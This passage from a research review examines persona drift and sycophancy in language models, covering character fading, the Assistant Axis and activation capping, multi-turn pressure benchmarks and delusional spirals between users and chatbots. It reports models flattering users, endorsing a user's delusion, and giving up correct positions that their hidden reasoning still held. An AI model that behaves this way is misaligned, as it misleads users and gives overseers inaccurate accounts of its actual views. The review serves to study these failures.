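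A fall in the sarcastic character's scores wouldn't by itself show a return to the default, because later messages might simply call for gentler answers. Reani and colleagues therefore compared each reply with the one the same model gave to the same message without a character. The distance to default on each trait is

D = |score in character − score without a character|.

If a sarcastic reply scores 5 for inappropriate communication and the default reply scores 1, D is 4. They averaged D over the traits relevant to each character and fitted a straight line to the average across the 100 turns. If the replies only became more erratic, D would tend to stay the same or grow. A steady fall in D means the two sets of replies are converging.

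| Model and character | Average distance, early to late turns | Fitted change over 100 turns (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, sarcastic | 2.78 to 1.16 | −2.47 (−2.70 to −2.24) |
| GPT-4o mini, sarcastic | 2.84 to 1.12 | −2.56 (−2.82 to −2.29) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, sarcastic | 3.80 to 3.65 | −0.23 (−0.33 to −0.14) |
| DeepSeek-V3, cold | 2.71 to 1.96 | −1.15 (−1.29 to −1.00) |
| GPT-4o mini, cold | 2.61 to 2.12 | −0.73 (−0.83 to −0.63) |
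| Gemini 2.5 Flash, cold | 2.97 to 2.51 | −0.69 (−0.78 to −0.60) |

The distance fell in all six cases, so the drift is directional, though Gemini's sarcasm barely weakened. In a separate test, only Gemini adopted a deliberately harmful character, and it did so in all 100 trials, so it may follow character instructions more closely than the other models.

Some of the convergence between the cold character and the default persona came from changes in the default replies. DeepSeek's cold replies rose by 0.82 points on both empathic language and anthropomorphism, but their distance from the default replies fell by 1.15. If the cold replies stayed below the default ones, the other 0.33 points must have come from the default replies becoming less warm and human. By the same calculation, the default replies account for 0.29 of Gemini's 0.69 points and 0.21 of GPT-4o mini's 0.73. For the sarcastic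 character in DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, nearly all of the convergence came from changes in the sarcastic replies.

The judge may have exaggerated the trend. Before scoring a reply, it received three human-rated examples from an earlier DeepSeek run, matched to the reply's character, subject and stage of the conversation. If the late replies in that run were no longer sarcastic, their low ratings could have lowered the judge's scores for late replies from any model. But Gemini's sarcastic replies were scored the same way and their scores hardly fell, so the examples can't explain the whole effect.

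These results don't show that the characters settle at the default. In the late turns, the sarcastic characters of DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini were still more than a point away from it, and a straight-line fit can't show whether the movement was levelling off. The speed of a character's movement also depends on more than its distance from the default. GPT-4o mini's two characters started at similar distances, but the sarcastic one moved more than three times as far.

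The subject of the conversation also mattered. The cold character's distance fell by 1.29 points in mental health and 0.92 in medicine, but only by about 0.6 in finance and entertainment. For the sarcastic character, the fall was largest in finance, at 2.45 points, and smallest in entertainment, at 1.02.

Newer models lose their characters too. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Judges rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average fell from 27.5 to 7.6 over 28 turns. After the first eight turns, repeating the whole character description slowed the decline by 35–38%, and a two-sentence reminder slowed it by 22–27%. No remedy stopped the decline, but the most effective one slowed it by 87%, using an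 instruction written to correct whichever symptoms the student was showing too little or too much at that point.

Leins and colleagues cite a possible mechanism that Li and colleagues proposed in 2024, in which the model may give a shrinking share of its attention to the system prompt, the opening instructions that describe the character, as a conversation grows. That would explain why reminders help. But the ADHD study measured decline from each student's starting point, not distance to the default assistant persona. A student who has finished complaining about lectures may show fewer symptoms without sounding any more like an assistant.

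### An agent that lost its name

A character can also disappear abruptly if its instructions disappear. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) investigates a failure in Paul, a personal agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.5. When its user sent an ordinary greeting over Discord, the agent referred to Paul as someone else and denied that it could send messages there. The agent had just received a series of "heartbeats", automated messages that prompt it to check whether anything needs doing. Fraile Navarro first suspected that these repeated exchanges had gradually displaced the character.

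The cause was a software fault. The program put Paul's description in the system prompt when a session began but left it out whenever the session resumed. The conversation history, including Paul's earlier messages, was still there.

Fraile Navarro recreated the fault with 1, 3, 7 or 15 heartbeats before a human message. None of the 20 sessions that kept Paul's description on every turn failed, but 37 of the 40 that had it only at the start did, including all ten with a single heartbeat. More heartbeats didn't make failure more likely. The change therefore happened abruptly after the description was lost, with no sign of a gradual build-up.

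The history could still keep the agent in character for a time. When a human conversation rich in details about Paul replaced the heartbeats, the agent kept its identity on the next turn in all 20 sessions. In five sessions, Fraile Navarro removed the description and then restored it within the same conversation, and each time the agent went back to speaking as Paul.

An agent could seem to recover without returning to its assigned character. In 13 of the 37 failed sessions, the agent resumed normal conversation after the user contradicted it. Fraile Navarro then collected 18 agents that had done this, including some from a larger repeat, and asked each who was speaking. One answered as Paul, and the other 17 identified primarily as Claude. All 17 agents in the comparison group, which had kept the description, answered as Paul.

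Fraile Navarro interprets this as a return to the model's trained default. However, about 27,000 characters of instructions from Claude Code, the software running the agent, remained in the system prompt, so the experiment can't show whether the identity came from the weights or from those instructions. It also covers only one model in one software set-up.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied the opposite movement, in which a model with no assigned character leaves its default persona. Each layer of a language model turns the text into lists of numbers called activations. Lu and colleagues looked for a direction in the space of these activations that tracks how closely a model is acting as its usual assistant. They studied three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

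Lu and colleagues drew up 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and wrote five different instructions for each. Each model answered 240 questions under each instruction, which produced 1,200 answers per role. A separate model filtered out answers that weren't in character. The researchers averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get one vector for each role, then did the same for answers given under neutral instructions such as "Respond as yourself".

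The Assistant Axis is a model's average activations for the neutral answers minus its average activations for the roles it fully played. Projecting a new reply's activations onto this direction gives a number that is high when the model is acting as its usual assistant.

Subtracting one average from another always gives some direction, so Lu and colleagues also checked whether this one was meaningful. They used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the roles differed most, without singling out the assistant. That direction closely resembled the Assistant Axis, with a similarity above 0.71 on a scale where 1 means identical, and the default persona lay near one end. When they pushed a model's activations away from the assistant, the model was more likely to invent a human name or a birthplace. Pushing further made Llama and Gemma write mystical prose, much like the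 "spiritual bliss" endings of Claude's self-play.

Lu and colleagues then tracked three models' positions on the axis through conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. One of three other models played the user. The tested models stayed within their usual assistant range in coding and writing conversations, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. This happened in all three, whichever model played the user.

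In one conversation, a user became convinced they were uncovering a new theory of AI consciousness. Qwen hedged at first, but as the user pushed back, it moved away from the assistant end and eventually told them, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In a separate test, Lu and colleagues found a moderate correlation (0.39 to 0.52) between a model's distance from the assistant end on one turn and how often it complied with a harmful request on the next.

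### Whether the movement accumulates

A model could move far from the assistant end of the axis through many small steps, or because the user's latest message calls for an unusual reply. To find out which, Lu and colleagues converted 15,000 user messages into embeddings and used them to predict the model's next position on the axis. The messages explained 53–77% of the variance in position, but only about 10% of the variance in the change from the previous reply.

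An accumulating walk would produce the opposite. If each message moved the model a step from its current position, the latest message would predict the change in position well but the position itself poorly, since most of the position would come from earlier steps.

The low figure for change is consistent with a model that has no memory of its earlier position. Suppose the latest message explains 65% of the variance in position and the rest is fresh noise. If the effects of successive messages have a correlation of 0.5, because conversations tend to stay on one subject, the latest message explains only about 12% of the variance in the change. The rest comes from noise and from the part of the previous message's effect that the latest message doesn't predict.

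Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mainly on the latest message rather than on its previous position. Their regressions support this indirectly, because they use only messages as predictors and leave out the previous position. The simulated user had also read the model's earlier replies, so the latest message may reflect drift that had already happened. A better test would ask a model the same question after different conversations.

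### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues also found a way to stop a model from moving too far, which they call activation capping. It sets a minimum, τ, for the position on the axis. If h is the list of activations at some layer and v is the axis, scaled to length 1, the rule is

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along v. With τ = 10, a position of 4 becomes 10, while a position of 12 stays the same. The rule leaves all other directions in the activations unchanged.

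Lu and colleagues set the minimum near the average position for ordinary assistant replies. They applied it to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Capping cut the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that use an assigned character to obtain harmful answers, and it did not reduce performance on four tests of general ability. When they replayed the conversation about AI consciousness with capping, Qwen no longer encouraged the user's delusion.

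These results show that low positions contribute to harmful replies, but not that the model has an attractor. Capping holds the activations in place, so it can't show whether they would have returned on their own.

In another conversation, a prompt made Qwen play an information broker who helped with insider trading. When the user began asking for ordinary explanations, Qwen's position moved back into the assistant range without capping, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated attempts. Lu and colleagues see this as evidence of an "Assistant attractor". But this is only one conversation, and requests for ordinary explanations keep models near the assistant end anyway, so the input could have caused the movement in both directions.

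### The same question after different histories

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, asked models the same questions after different histories. They collected 57 long working sessions with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. At chosen points they copied an agent's context, added a short unrelated question and then discarded the copy, so the question could not affect the session. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length and turn structure.

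A judge scored the answers from 0 to 3, with 3 for a fully assistant-like answer. The drift gap is the average score after filler text minus the average score after the real session, so a positive gap means the session made the model less assistant-like. One model said it had no preferences when asked for its favourite programming language after filler text, but it chose Python after a coding session.

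Ding and colleagues first tested 23 models on the history of a single Claude Code session with 9,643 agent steps. Seventeen had gaps of at least 0.30, all positive. Among models tested at all 12 points in the session, the gap ranged from −0.15 for Command R7B to 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5. But every model read the same transcript, which Claude had helped to write. For most of them, the test measured how much another model's work influenced their answers, which may not reflect how they would drift in their own sessions.

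History clearly affects the answers, but the effect doesn't grow as sessions go on. Across all 57 sessions, the gap was already there at the first of ten evenly spaced checkpoints and declined slightly afterwards. Near the start of the representative session, some models changed almost immediately and others after tens of steps.

Summarising the history through compaction did not reset the gap either. Across the sessions' 169 compactions, the gap changed by an average of only −0.03. This is probably because the gap depends on the kind of text in the context, and a summary of coding work is still text about coding work. Shuffled sessions and unrelated ones produced similar gaps, which fits this explanation.

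*Measuring What Persists* (Tanner, 2026) gives a smaller example of a context's content mattering more than its length. One agent seemed to lose its character as its context grew, because the text used to pad the context was repetitive. With varied padding, Tanner found no measurable change up to 150,000 tokens.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its timing. In the main analysis of all 57 sessions, which used Claude Sonnet 5, the average gap was only 0.165. Ding and colleagues compared five judges and found that even whether the average gap was positive or negative depended on the judge. The judges' rankings of models by gap size were more consistent. In tests added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, while GPT-6 had almost none.

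Inserting a short exchange before the question brought nearly every model close to the top score. The exchange reminded the model that it was an AI with no aesthetic preferences and included an example of the required answer format. This result is unsurprising, since several of the questions are about preferences. It shows that an instruction can override the effect of the history, but not that the model would return to its default without one.

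### Values that were wrong from the start

A bias present in the first reply isn't drift, even if every copy of a model shares it. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) separated initial bias from drift in simulated societies. They gave about 1,200 agents backgrounds and values from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs. The agents then discussed subjects such as water limits for farmers and the retirement age, averaging about six conversations each. After every conversation, an agent saved a summary to read before the next one.

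The survey places values on two scales, one from traditional to secular and the other from survival (an emphasis on economic and physical security) to self-expression. Under the stricter of two scoring rules, Atif and colleagues counted an agent as faithful if its first two conversations clearly leaned towards its assigned values. They counted it as having drifted if its values over its whole history differed from those in the first two conversations.

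| Model | Faithful in the first two conversations | Drifted later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% |

Few agents drifted, but the population's final values differed greatly from the assigned ones. Agents with both traditional and survival values made up 10.3% of the assigned population, but their final share was 18.4% for GPT-4o, 37.2% for Gemini and 39.2% for Gemma. Agents with moderate values on both scales became less common. Someone who compared only the assigned and final values might conclude that conversation had gradually pulled the population towards traditional and survival values.

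However, the low drift rates don't prove that the error was there from the first reply. The baseline covers two whole conversations, and Ding and colleagues found that models can change within tens of steps. If an agent lost its assigned values halfway through its first conversation, Atif and colleagues would count that as an initial failure. Their measure of later drift also compares the first two conversations with a history that includes them, which makes any change look smaller. Scoring the first reply separately would show how much of the distortion is initial bias.

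When Atif and colleagues removed demographic details from the agents' backgrounds in a smaller test with 82 agents, the share of faithful agents rose to 71% for GPT-4o and 68% for Gemini. These details therefore seem to have interfered with the agents' assigned values from early on.

### What "default" means in each study

These studies use different reference points. Reani and colleagues compare each reply with the one the same model would give at that point in the conversation without a character, so their default can change as the conversation goes on. Lu and colleagues define the default as a fixed position in a model's activations, averaged over answers to general questions. Ding and colleagues use the model's answers after meaningless text, and Fraile Navarro uses the name an agent gives itself. Atif and colleagues measure only departures from the assigned values, not a default.

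A model can therefore move towards one default and away from another. Suppose a cold character in a mental health conversation gradually becomes warmer. Reani and colleagues would measure this as movement towards the reply the model would have given without the character. But in therapy-like conversations, even a model with no assigned character moves away from the assistant end of Lu and colleagues' axis. Both movements could be shifts towards the emotional tone of the conversation. This is a conjecture, because the two groups used different models and conversations, and Reani and colleagues' default replies became slightly less warm on average across all four subjects.

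Models leave the assistant range in therapy conversations but stay within it while coding. This fits better with an end state that depends on the instructions, the latest message and the kind of text in the context than with a single fixed attractor. An assigned character would then fade towards how the model would behave in that conversation without it. Paul's reversion also fits, since it followed a change in the instructions. The simulated societies are harder to explain this way, because Atif and colleagues' agents shifted towards traditional and survival values, while the earlier surveys they cite found that models leaned towards Western, liberal views.

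An experimenter could test for a fixed attractor by taking a model whose sarcasm had faded and a copy that had drifted during a therapy conversation, then giving both the same 20 messages on a new subject. If both ended at the same position on the Assistant Axis regardless of the subject, that would support a fixed attractor. If they converged on one position for coding and another for grief, the subject would be determining where they ended up.

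## Growing agreement with the user

A model's context also contains the user's opinions, and the model may drift towards them, as Qwen did in Lu and colleagues' conversation about AI consciousness. This was an example of sycophancy, in which a model agrees with or flatters a user despite the evidence or its own first answer. Sycophancy counts as drift only if the agreement grows during a conversation or as the model stores more information about the user.

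### Why training for approval favours agreement

Developers train assistants partly on human approval. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers then train the assistant to give answers that the second model scores highly. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) attributes sycophancy to this process, because users often give positive feedback to answers they find agreeable. If people choose the agreeable answer slightly more often than its quality justifies, training rewards agreement itself. Human ratings may not be the only source, though. Ko and Geiping point out that sycophancy also appears in models trained with constitutional feedback, where a model judges answers against written principles.

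Studies disagree about how much agreement people want. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated a strongly sycophantic assistant 4.47 out of 5 for respect and one designed to be objective 3.66. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), most people who could choose an AI for discussing personal dilemmas chose a sycophantic one, because the conversation was easy and made them feel understood. But in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), Conlon and Schwardmann found that making a standard chatbot more sycophantic made it less useful and less enjoyable to its users.

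These results are compatible if approval rises with agreement up to roughly the level of current assistants and then levels off or falls. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* fits this pattern, since its ordinary assistant scored about as well as its sycophantic ones. If so, training on approval would push models towards that level of agreement but not far beyond it.

Training can explain why a model tends to agree with the user in any one reply. Agreement could then grow because each concession stays in the context and becomes a precedent for the next reply. An assistant with a memory can also save the user's opinions and carry them into the next conversation.

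*Lost in Delusion* (2026) gives some evidence that emotional validation has a cumulative effect in conversations with delusional or distressed users. Models scored lower on safety intervention after longer streaks of validation (a correlation of about −0.33). But in the delusional conversations, longer streaks of hedging went with higher scores (0.42), so the pattern doesn't hold for every kind of soft reply. These are correlations, and a user being in a worse state might cause both the validation and the poor intervention.

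### Counting the turns until a model gives way

One way to measure growing agreement is to contradict a model repeatedly and record when it changes its position. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) introduced SYCON Bench, a benchmark that does this in 500 conversations of five turns. It records the turn on which a model first abandons its position and how often the model switches positions. *FIGS* (2026) objects that the simulated user never gives a good reason to change. A model that ignored all evidence would therefore score as well as one that changed its position only when given a good reason.

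*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) extended the pressure to 25 turns. It used 100 questions that rest on a false belief, such as the idea that traffic lights detect cars by weight, and 100 that rest on a stereotype. Claude Sonnet 5 played a user who never gave in and chose a new argument after reading each reply. It also scored the replies, including its own when it was the model under test. A model counted as having collapsed when it stated the false belief as a general truth in its own voice. A human checked 100 of the verdicts and agreed with 88.

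The table gives the percentage of false-belief conversations that had collapsed by each turn. The last row shows the percentages for a hypothetical model with a 5% chance of collapsing on every turn.

| Model | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 15 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 93 | 96 | 97 | 97 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 76 | 85 | 90 | 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 62 | 70 | 72 | 74 |
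| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 45 | 53 | 58 | 65 |
| Fixed 5% chance per turn | 23 | 40 | 54 | 64 | 72 |

The percentages can only rise, because Tang and colleagues ended each conversation at the first collapse. The imaginary model never weakens, yet its row looks much like GPT-5.6 Terra's. The rise shows that short tests miss many failures, but it isn't evidence that the pressure gradually weakens models.

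If each concession made the next one easier, conversations that had not yet collapsed should become more likely to collapse over time. For Claude Sonnet 5, 34% of the surviving conversations collapsed in turns 6 to 10, but only 7% in turns 21 to 25. This decline doesn't settle the matter, because the questions on which a model is weakest drop out first. It is more telling that a fall in how firmly a model held its position did not reliably predict a later collapse. The models that resisted best were also more likely to recover after a partial concession, which also counts against the idea.

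Some models write out their reasoning before they reply. In 50–89% of the collapses where Tang and colleagues could check this reasoning, depending on the model and type of question, it still contained the correct position that the reply gave up. In its reasoning about the traffic lights, DeepSeek called agreement a lie and planned to add a corrective note, but its reply left the note out.

How much a model agrees also depends on the kind of pressure. On the false-belief questions, DeepSeek gave in by turn 5 in 50% of conversations with the adaptive user, but in only 20% when the user followed SYCON Bench's fixed script. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) replayed the same answers from eleven models with and without a line of pushback. The models' ranking under an opposing opinion was almost unrelated to their ranking under a bare challenge such as "Are you sure?" A bare challenge gives the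 model no opinion to move towards, so if the model then changes its answer, the change may reflect instability with no consistent direction.

### Conversation history and stored profiles

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied agreement when the user doesn't push back. They had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. Five models then gave advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Each prompt ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?". Jain and colleagues counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

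The models answered with no context, with a student's full chat history, or with a memory profile that a model had extracted from that history. The changes in the table are regression estimates in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic without context | Change with chat history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
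| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

Context length can't explain these results, because in three models a short profile had a much larger effect than the full history. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the information about the user.

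Much of the effect of chat history may have little to do with the user. When Jain and colleagues filled the context with synthetic conversations that contained no personal details, agreement rose by 5 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. The students' own histories raised it by 4, 12 and 25 points respectively. Llama's figures are the least reliable, because Jain and colleagues had to discard the 38% of students' histories that made its output degrade into nonsense.

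On political subjects, a longer context raised agreement only when the model could infer the user's politics. Students rated how closely a model's explanations matched their own views, on a scale from 1 to 4. Adding their chat history made no significant difference by itself for Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 Mini. But the match improved by 0.20 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.12 points for GPT-4.1 Mini with each step on a five-step scale of how accurately the model inferred the student's politics.

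Jain and colleagues tested each student's history only once, after the two weeks. They expect a longer period to produce stronger mirroring, but their data can't show whether agreement was still growing.

### Belief spirals between user and chatbot

In all these tests, the user's opinion stayed fixed. But real users can change their opinions in response to a chatbot that agrees with them, and the two might then push each other further from the truth.

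Chandra and colleagues simulated such a loop with an ideally rational user who starts out unsure whether a claim is true. In each round, the user states an opinion, picked at random according to how likely they currently think the claim is. The chatbot replies with one piece of evidence. If it is being sycophantic, it chooses or invents whatever best supports that opinion. The user treats the evidence as impartial and updates their belief. Each piece changes the odds by a factor of 1.5, so once one side has 12 more pieces than the other, the user is over 99% certain.

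When the chatbot was always sycophantic, half of the simulated users became certain of the false answer. A user's early opinions determined which side they ended on, so this is close to run-specific lock-in with two possible outcomes. Restricting the chatbot to true facts and warning the user about sycophancy each made false certainty less common. Even together, they did not eliminate it, because a chatbot can mislead by choosing which true facts to mention.

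Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, analysed a milder chatbot that generates the evidence a user would expect to see if their stated guess were correct. They proved that the average belief across many such users doesn't change. Suppose a user gives a theory a probability of 60%, and the evidence is as strong as in the simulation above. Supporting evidence then arrives 52% of the time and raises their belief to 69%. The rest of the time, contrary evidence lowers it to 50%, so the average stays at 60%. After enough rounds, however, nearly everyone is certain, with about 60% accepting the theory and 40% rejecting it, whether or not it is true.

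Batista and Griffiths then asked 557 people to work out a rule for sequences of three numbers, starting from 2-4-6. The rule was that all the numbers must be even. Of those who saw random sequences of even numbers, 29.5% found it, compared with 5.9% of those who used an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot. The ordinary chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as sycophantic prompting did. But people shown sequences chosen to confirm their guess were not significantly less likely to find the rule than people shown sequences chosen to contradict it (8.4% against 14.1%). The experiment shows that the ordinary chatbot was a poor source of evidence, but it is less clear that confirmation was the reason.

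Conlon and Schwardmann found that talking to a chatbot reduced disagreement between people, the opposite of what a spiral would produce. Their 1,500 participants stated which way they were leaning before making decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to another person. The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it, but people who leaned in opposite directions still ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who hadn't talked to a chatbot. A more sycophantic version weakened this effect but did not drive people further apart than having no chatbot.

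Conlon and Schwardmann think the useful information in the replies outweighed the flattery, and accuracy did improve on tasks with a correct answer. Their participants had only one conversation about each decision, so the result doesn't rule out spirals in people who discuss a single belief for weeks.

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected the logs of 19 users who had shown delusional thinking and reported psychological harm. Most of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, though the paper gives the share as more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another.

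Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used logs from this project to estimate how much each delusional message raised the odds of later ones. A user's message strongly affected the chatbot, but the effect faded almost at once. The effect of a chatbot's own message on its later ones halved after about 2.5 further chatbot messages. At that rate, the combined effect of a steady stream of delusional messages would level off at three or four times that of a single message, as older effects faded. On average, a chatbot's earlier messages roughly tripled the odds that its next one would be delusional, while the user's messages raised them by about a quarter.

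Mehta and colleagues conclude that users start delusions and chatbots sustain them. Other researchers suspect that the delusions would have developed in much the same way whatever the chatbot wrote. A model in which users and chatbots influence each other fit the logs better than one in which chatbots had no influence on users, but this shows only that the chatbots' messages helped to predict the users' later ones. A change of subject could make both sides more likely to write something delusional, and the logs contain no comparison group of people who used equally agreeable chatbots without harm.

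When Moore and colleagues could identify the model in a conversation, it was usually GPT-4o. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that the later ChatGPT-5 reinforced delusions less than its predecessor, but was still sycophantic and rarely pushed back.

### Two users with opposite opinions

A model's opinions can look as if they are drifting at random even when the model moves steadily towards each user's opinion. Suppose one user's opinion is −1 and another's is +1. The model starts at 0 with each user and closes 20% of the remaining gap on every turn. After t turns with a user whose opinion is u, the model's opinion is u × (1 − 0.8ᵗ).

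| Turn | Model with user at −1 | Model with user at +1 | Average of the two | Distance from own user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.20 | +0.20 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 5 | −0.67 | +0.67 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 10 | −0.89 | +0.89 | 0 | 0.11 |

Pooling the model's opinions across runs gives an average that stays at 0 and a spread that grows, which looks like random-walk drift. But the distance between the model's opinion and the user's falls from 1 to about 0.11 in every run. The same drift looks undirected or directional depending only on the scale used to measure it.

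The wrong scale can reverse the result of a test for a restoring force. Between turns 1 and 2, the model at +0.20 moves up by 0.16 and the model at −0.20 moves down by 0.16. Regressing each change on the opinion before it would show a push away from 0, but regressing it on distance from the user would show a pull toward the user of 20% of that distance per turn.

The studies by Jain and colleagues and by Conlon and Schwardmann avoid this problem because they measure agreement with each person's own views or the gap between people with opposite leanings. A study also needs users on both sides. If every user held +1, the model would reach +1 in every run, and a researcher might mistake this for the model's own opinion. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* deals with a similar problem by balancing its yes/no questions over two phrasings, which helps separate agreement with the user from a tendency to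 give one verdict.

### Whether the model or the pair has the end state

In this example, the model tends to close the gap, but the opinion it ends up with comes from the user, so the end state depends on both. A developer who questioned the model alone would find it at 0 and see nothing wrong.

The user's opinion may also move. If the user who starts at +1 also closes 5% of the gap on each turn, the two meet at +0.8. The model has been sycophantic, yet the user has become less extreme, much as in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. This kind of compromise can't produce a spiral, because neither side goes beyond the range of their starting opinions. A spiral requires something that amplifies the belief, such as a user who treats the model's agreement as new evidence.

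Changing the user halfway through would show how much the end state depends on the current user. If the model at +0.89 switched to a user at −1 and followed the same rule, it would fall below 0 within three turns and reach −0.80 after ten. If its own earlier messages held it in place, as Mehta and colleagues' results suggest they might, it would stay near +0.89 for longer. Tang and colleagues could test this by having their simulated user change sides after a collapse.

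Whether an end state belongs to the model alone or to the model and user together affects how to correct it. Starting a new conversation, for instance, doesn't change the user's opinion, and the user or a stored profile may reintroduce it. In one of Moore and colleagues' logs, the user asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted it into several new conversations. Small corrections may also fail. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) models the feedback between user and chatbot and finds that, above a critical strength, the user's opinion has two stable states, one of them delusional. In that model, a small correction fades, and only one large enough to move the opinion past the boundary between the two states lasts.

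Developers can use training to reduce the part of the problem that comes from the model. Tang and colleagues found that all four commercial models resisted stereotypes better than factual errors. They suggest this is because safety training penalises models for endorsing stereotypes, while no equivalent training teaches them to defend correct facts.

Another remedy, suggested by Jain and colleagues, is for models to detect their own sycophancy by comparing a reply with the one they would give without the conversation or the profile. In the two-user example, the reply without context would stay at 0, so the gap would be obvious by turn 10. But the check would also flag a model that had changed its mind because the user gave it good evidence.

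## Dialogue agents and the test for a restoring force

Another way to look for drift is to compare a model, turn by turn, with a stronger model that has the same goal. Dongre and colleagues did this to see whether a model's divergence from its goal keeps growing during a conversation or levels off. They concluded that it levels off because a restoring force pulls it back. Their data support the levelling off, at least over short conversations, but not the restoring force.

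### Measuring divergence from GPT-4.1

On every turn, Dongre and colleagues gave the test model and GPT-4.1 the same conversation and compared the probabilities that each assigned to the next token. GPT-4.1 always had the original goal in its context, so they used its probabilities as a stand-in for behaviour that keeps to the goal. They measured the gap with the KL divergence,

D = Σ q(y) × ln(q(y)/p(y)),

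where q(y) is the test model's probability for token y and p(y) is GPT-4.1's. D is 0 when the two models agree exactly. It grows when the test model favours tokens that GPT-4.1 thinks unlikely. Suppose GPT-4.1 is equally likely to continue a sentence with "however" or "but", while the test model chooses "however" 80% of the time. Then D is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19.

In the first task, a model had to rewrite a passage on each of eight turns. Each rewrite had to use three bullet points and a formal academic tone, and be 100–200 words long. From the second turn on, the user made requests that conflicted with these rules, such as asking for a more conversational tone or a personal anecdote. The test models were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2 7B. In some runs, Dongre and colleagues restated the rules on turns 3 and 6.

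The second task used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles shopping orders and flight bookings for a simulated customer. The test models played the customer, who had a fixed goal and personality, and the agent's replies were the same for every model. In one conversation, a customer instructed not to reveal their date of birth revealed it anyway. The conversations lasted up to ten turns, and some included reminders of the goal on turns 4 and 7.

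D did not grow steadily in either task. On τ-bench without reminders, D averaged 5.8 for Llama 8B, 6.8 for Qwen and 6.9 for Llama 70B, and it stayed in a fairly narrow band from early to late turns. In the rewriting task, its running average levelled off at about 17.5 for Llama 8B and 15 for Llama 70B.

Llama and GPT-4.1 would choose different words even at the start of a conversation, so much of D may already be present on the first turn. Only the change in D after that turn could be drift, so these levels don't show how far the models drifted.

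### The regression

Dongre and colleagues describe the change from one turn to the next as

D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + η(t) − δ(t),

where g is the average change at a given divergence, η is noise and δ is the effect of a reminder. If g is positive when D is low and negative when D is high, D has an equilibrium in between, where the average change is zero.

They also derive a limit on how far D can end up from this equilibrium. But the derivation assumes that each turn shrinks the remaining distance by a constant factor, which is already a restoring force. The evidence for such a force has to come from the data, and for that they fit a straight line,

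ΔD = a + bD + noise,

where ΔD is the change from one turn to the next. A negative b means that high values tend to be followed by falls, and the line puts the equilibrium at −a/b. For Llama 8B without reminders, a is 29.2 and b is −1.43, so the equilibrium is 20.4.

The table shows the published fits. R² is the share of the variance in ΔD that the line explains, and the last column is the rank correlation between D and ΔD. The bottom row gives the values expected for a long series of independent, normally distributed noise.

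| Model | Slope b | Equilibrium | R² | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.96 | 1.8 | 0.49 | −0.32 |
| GPT-4.1, reminders | −1.25 | 0.6 | 0.63 | −0.89 |
| Llama 70B | −1.05 | 14.8 | 0.49 | −0.75 |
| Llama 70B, reminders | −1.01 | 15.7 | 0.28 | −0.54 |
| Llama 8B | −1.43 | 20.4 | 0.72 | −0.89 |
| Llama 8B, reminders | −2.44 | 17.6 | 0.54 | −0.82 |
| Independent noise | −1 | The fixed level | 0.50 | −0.69 |

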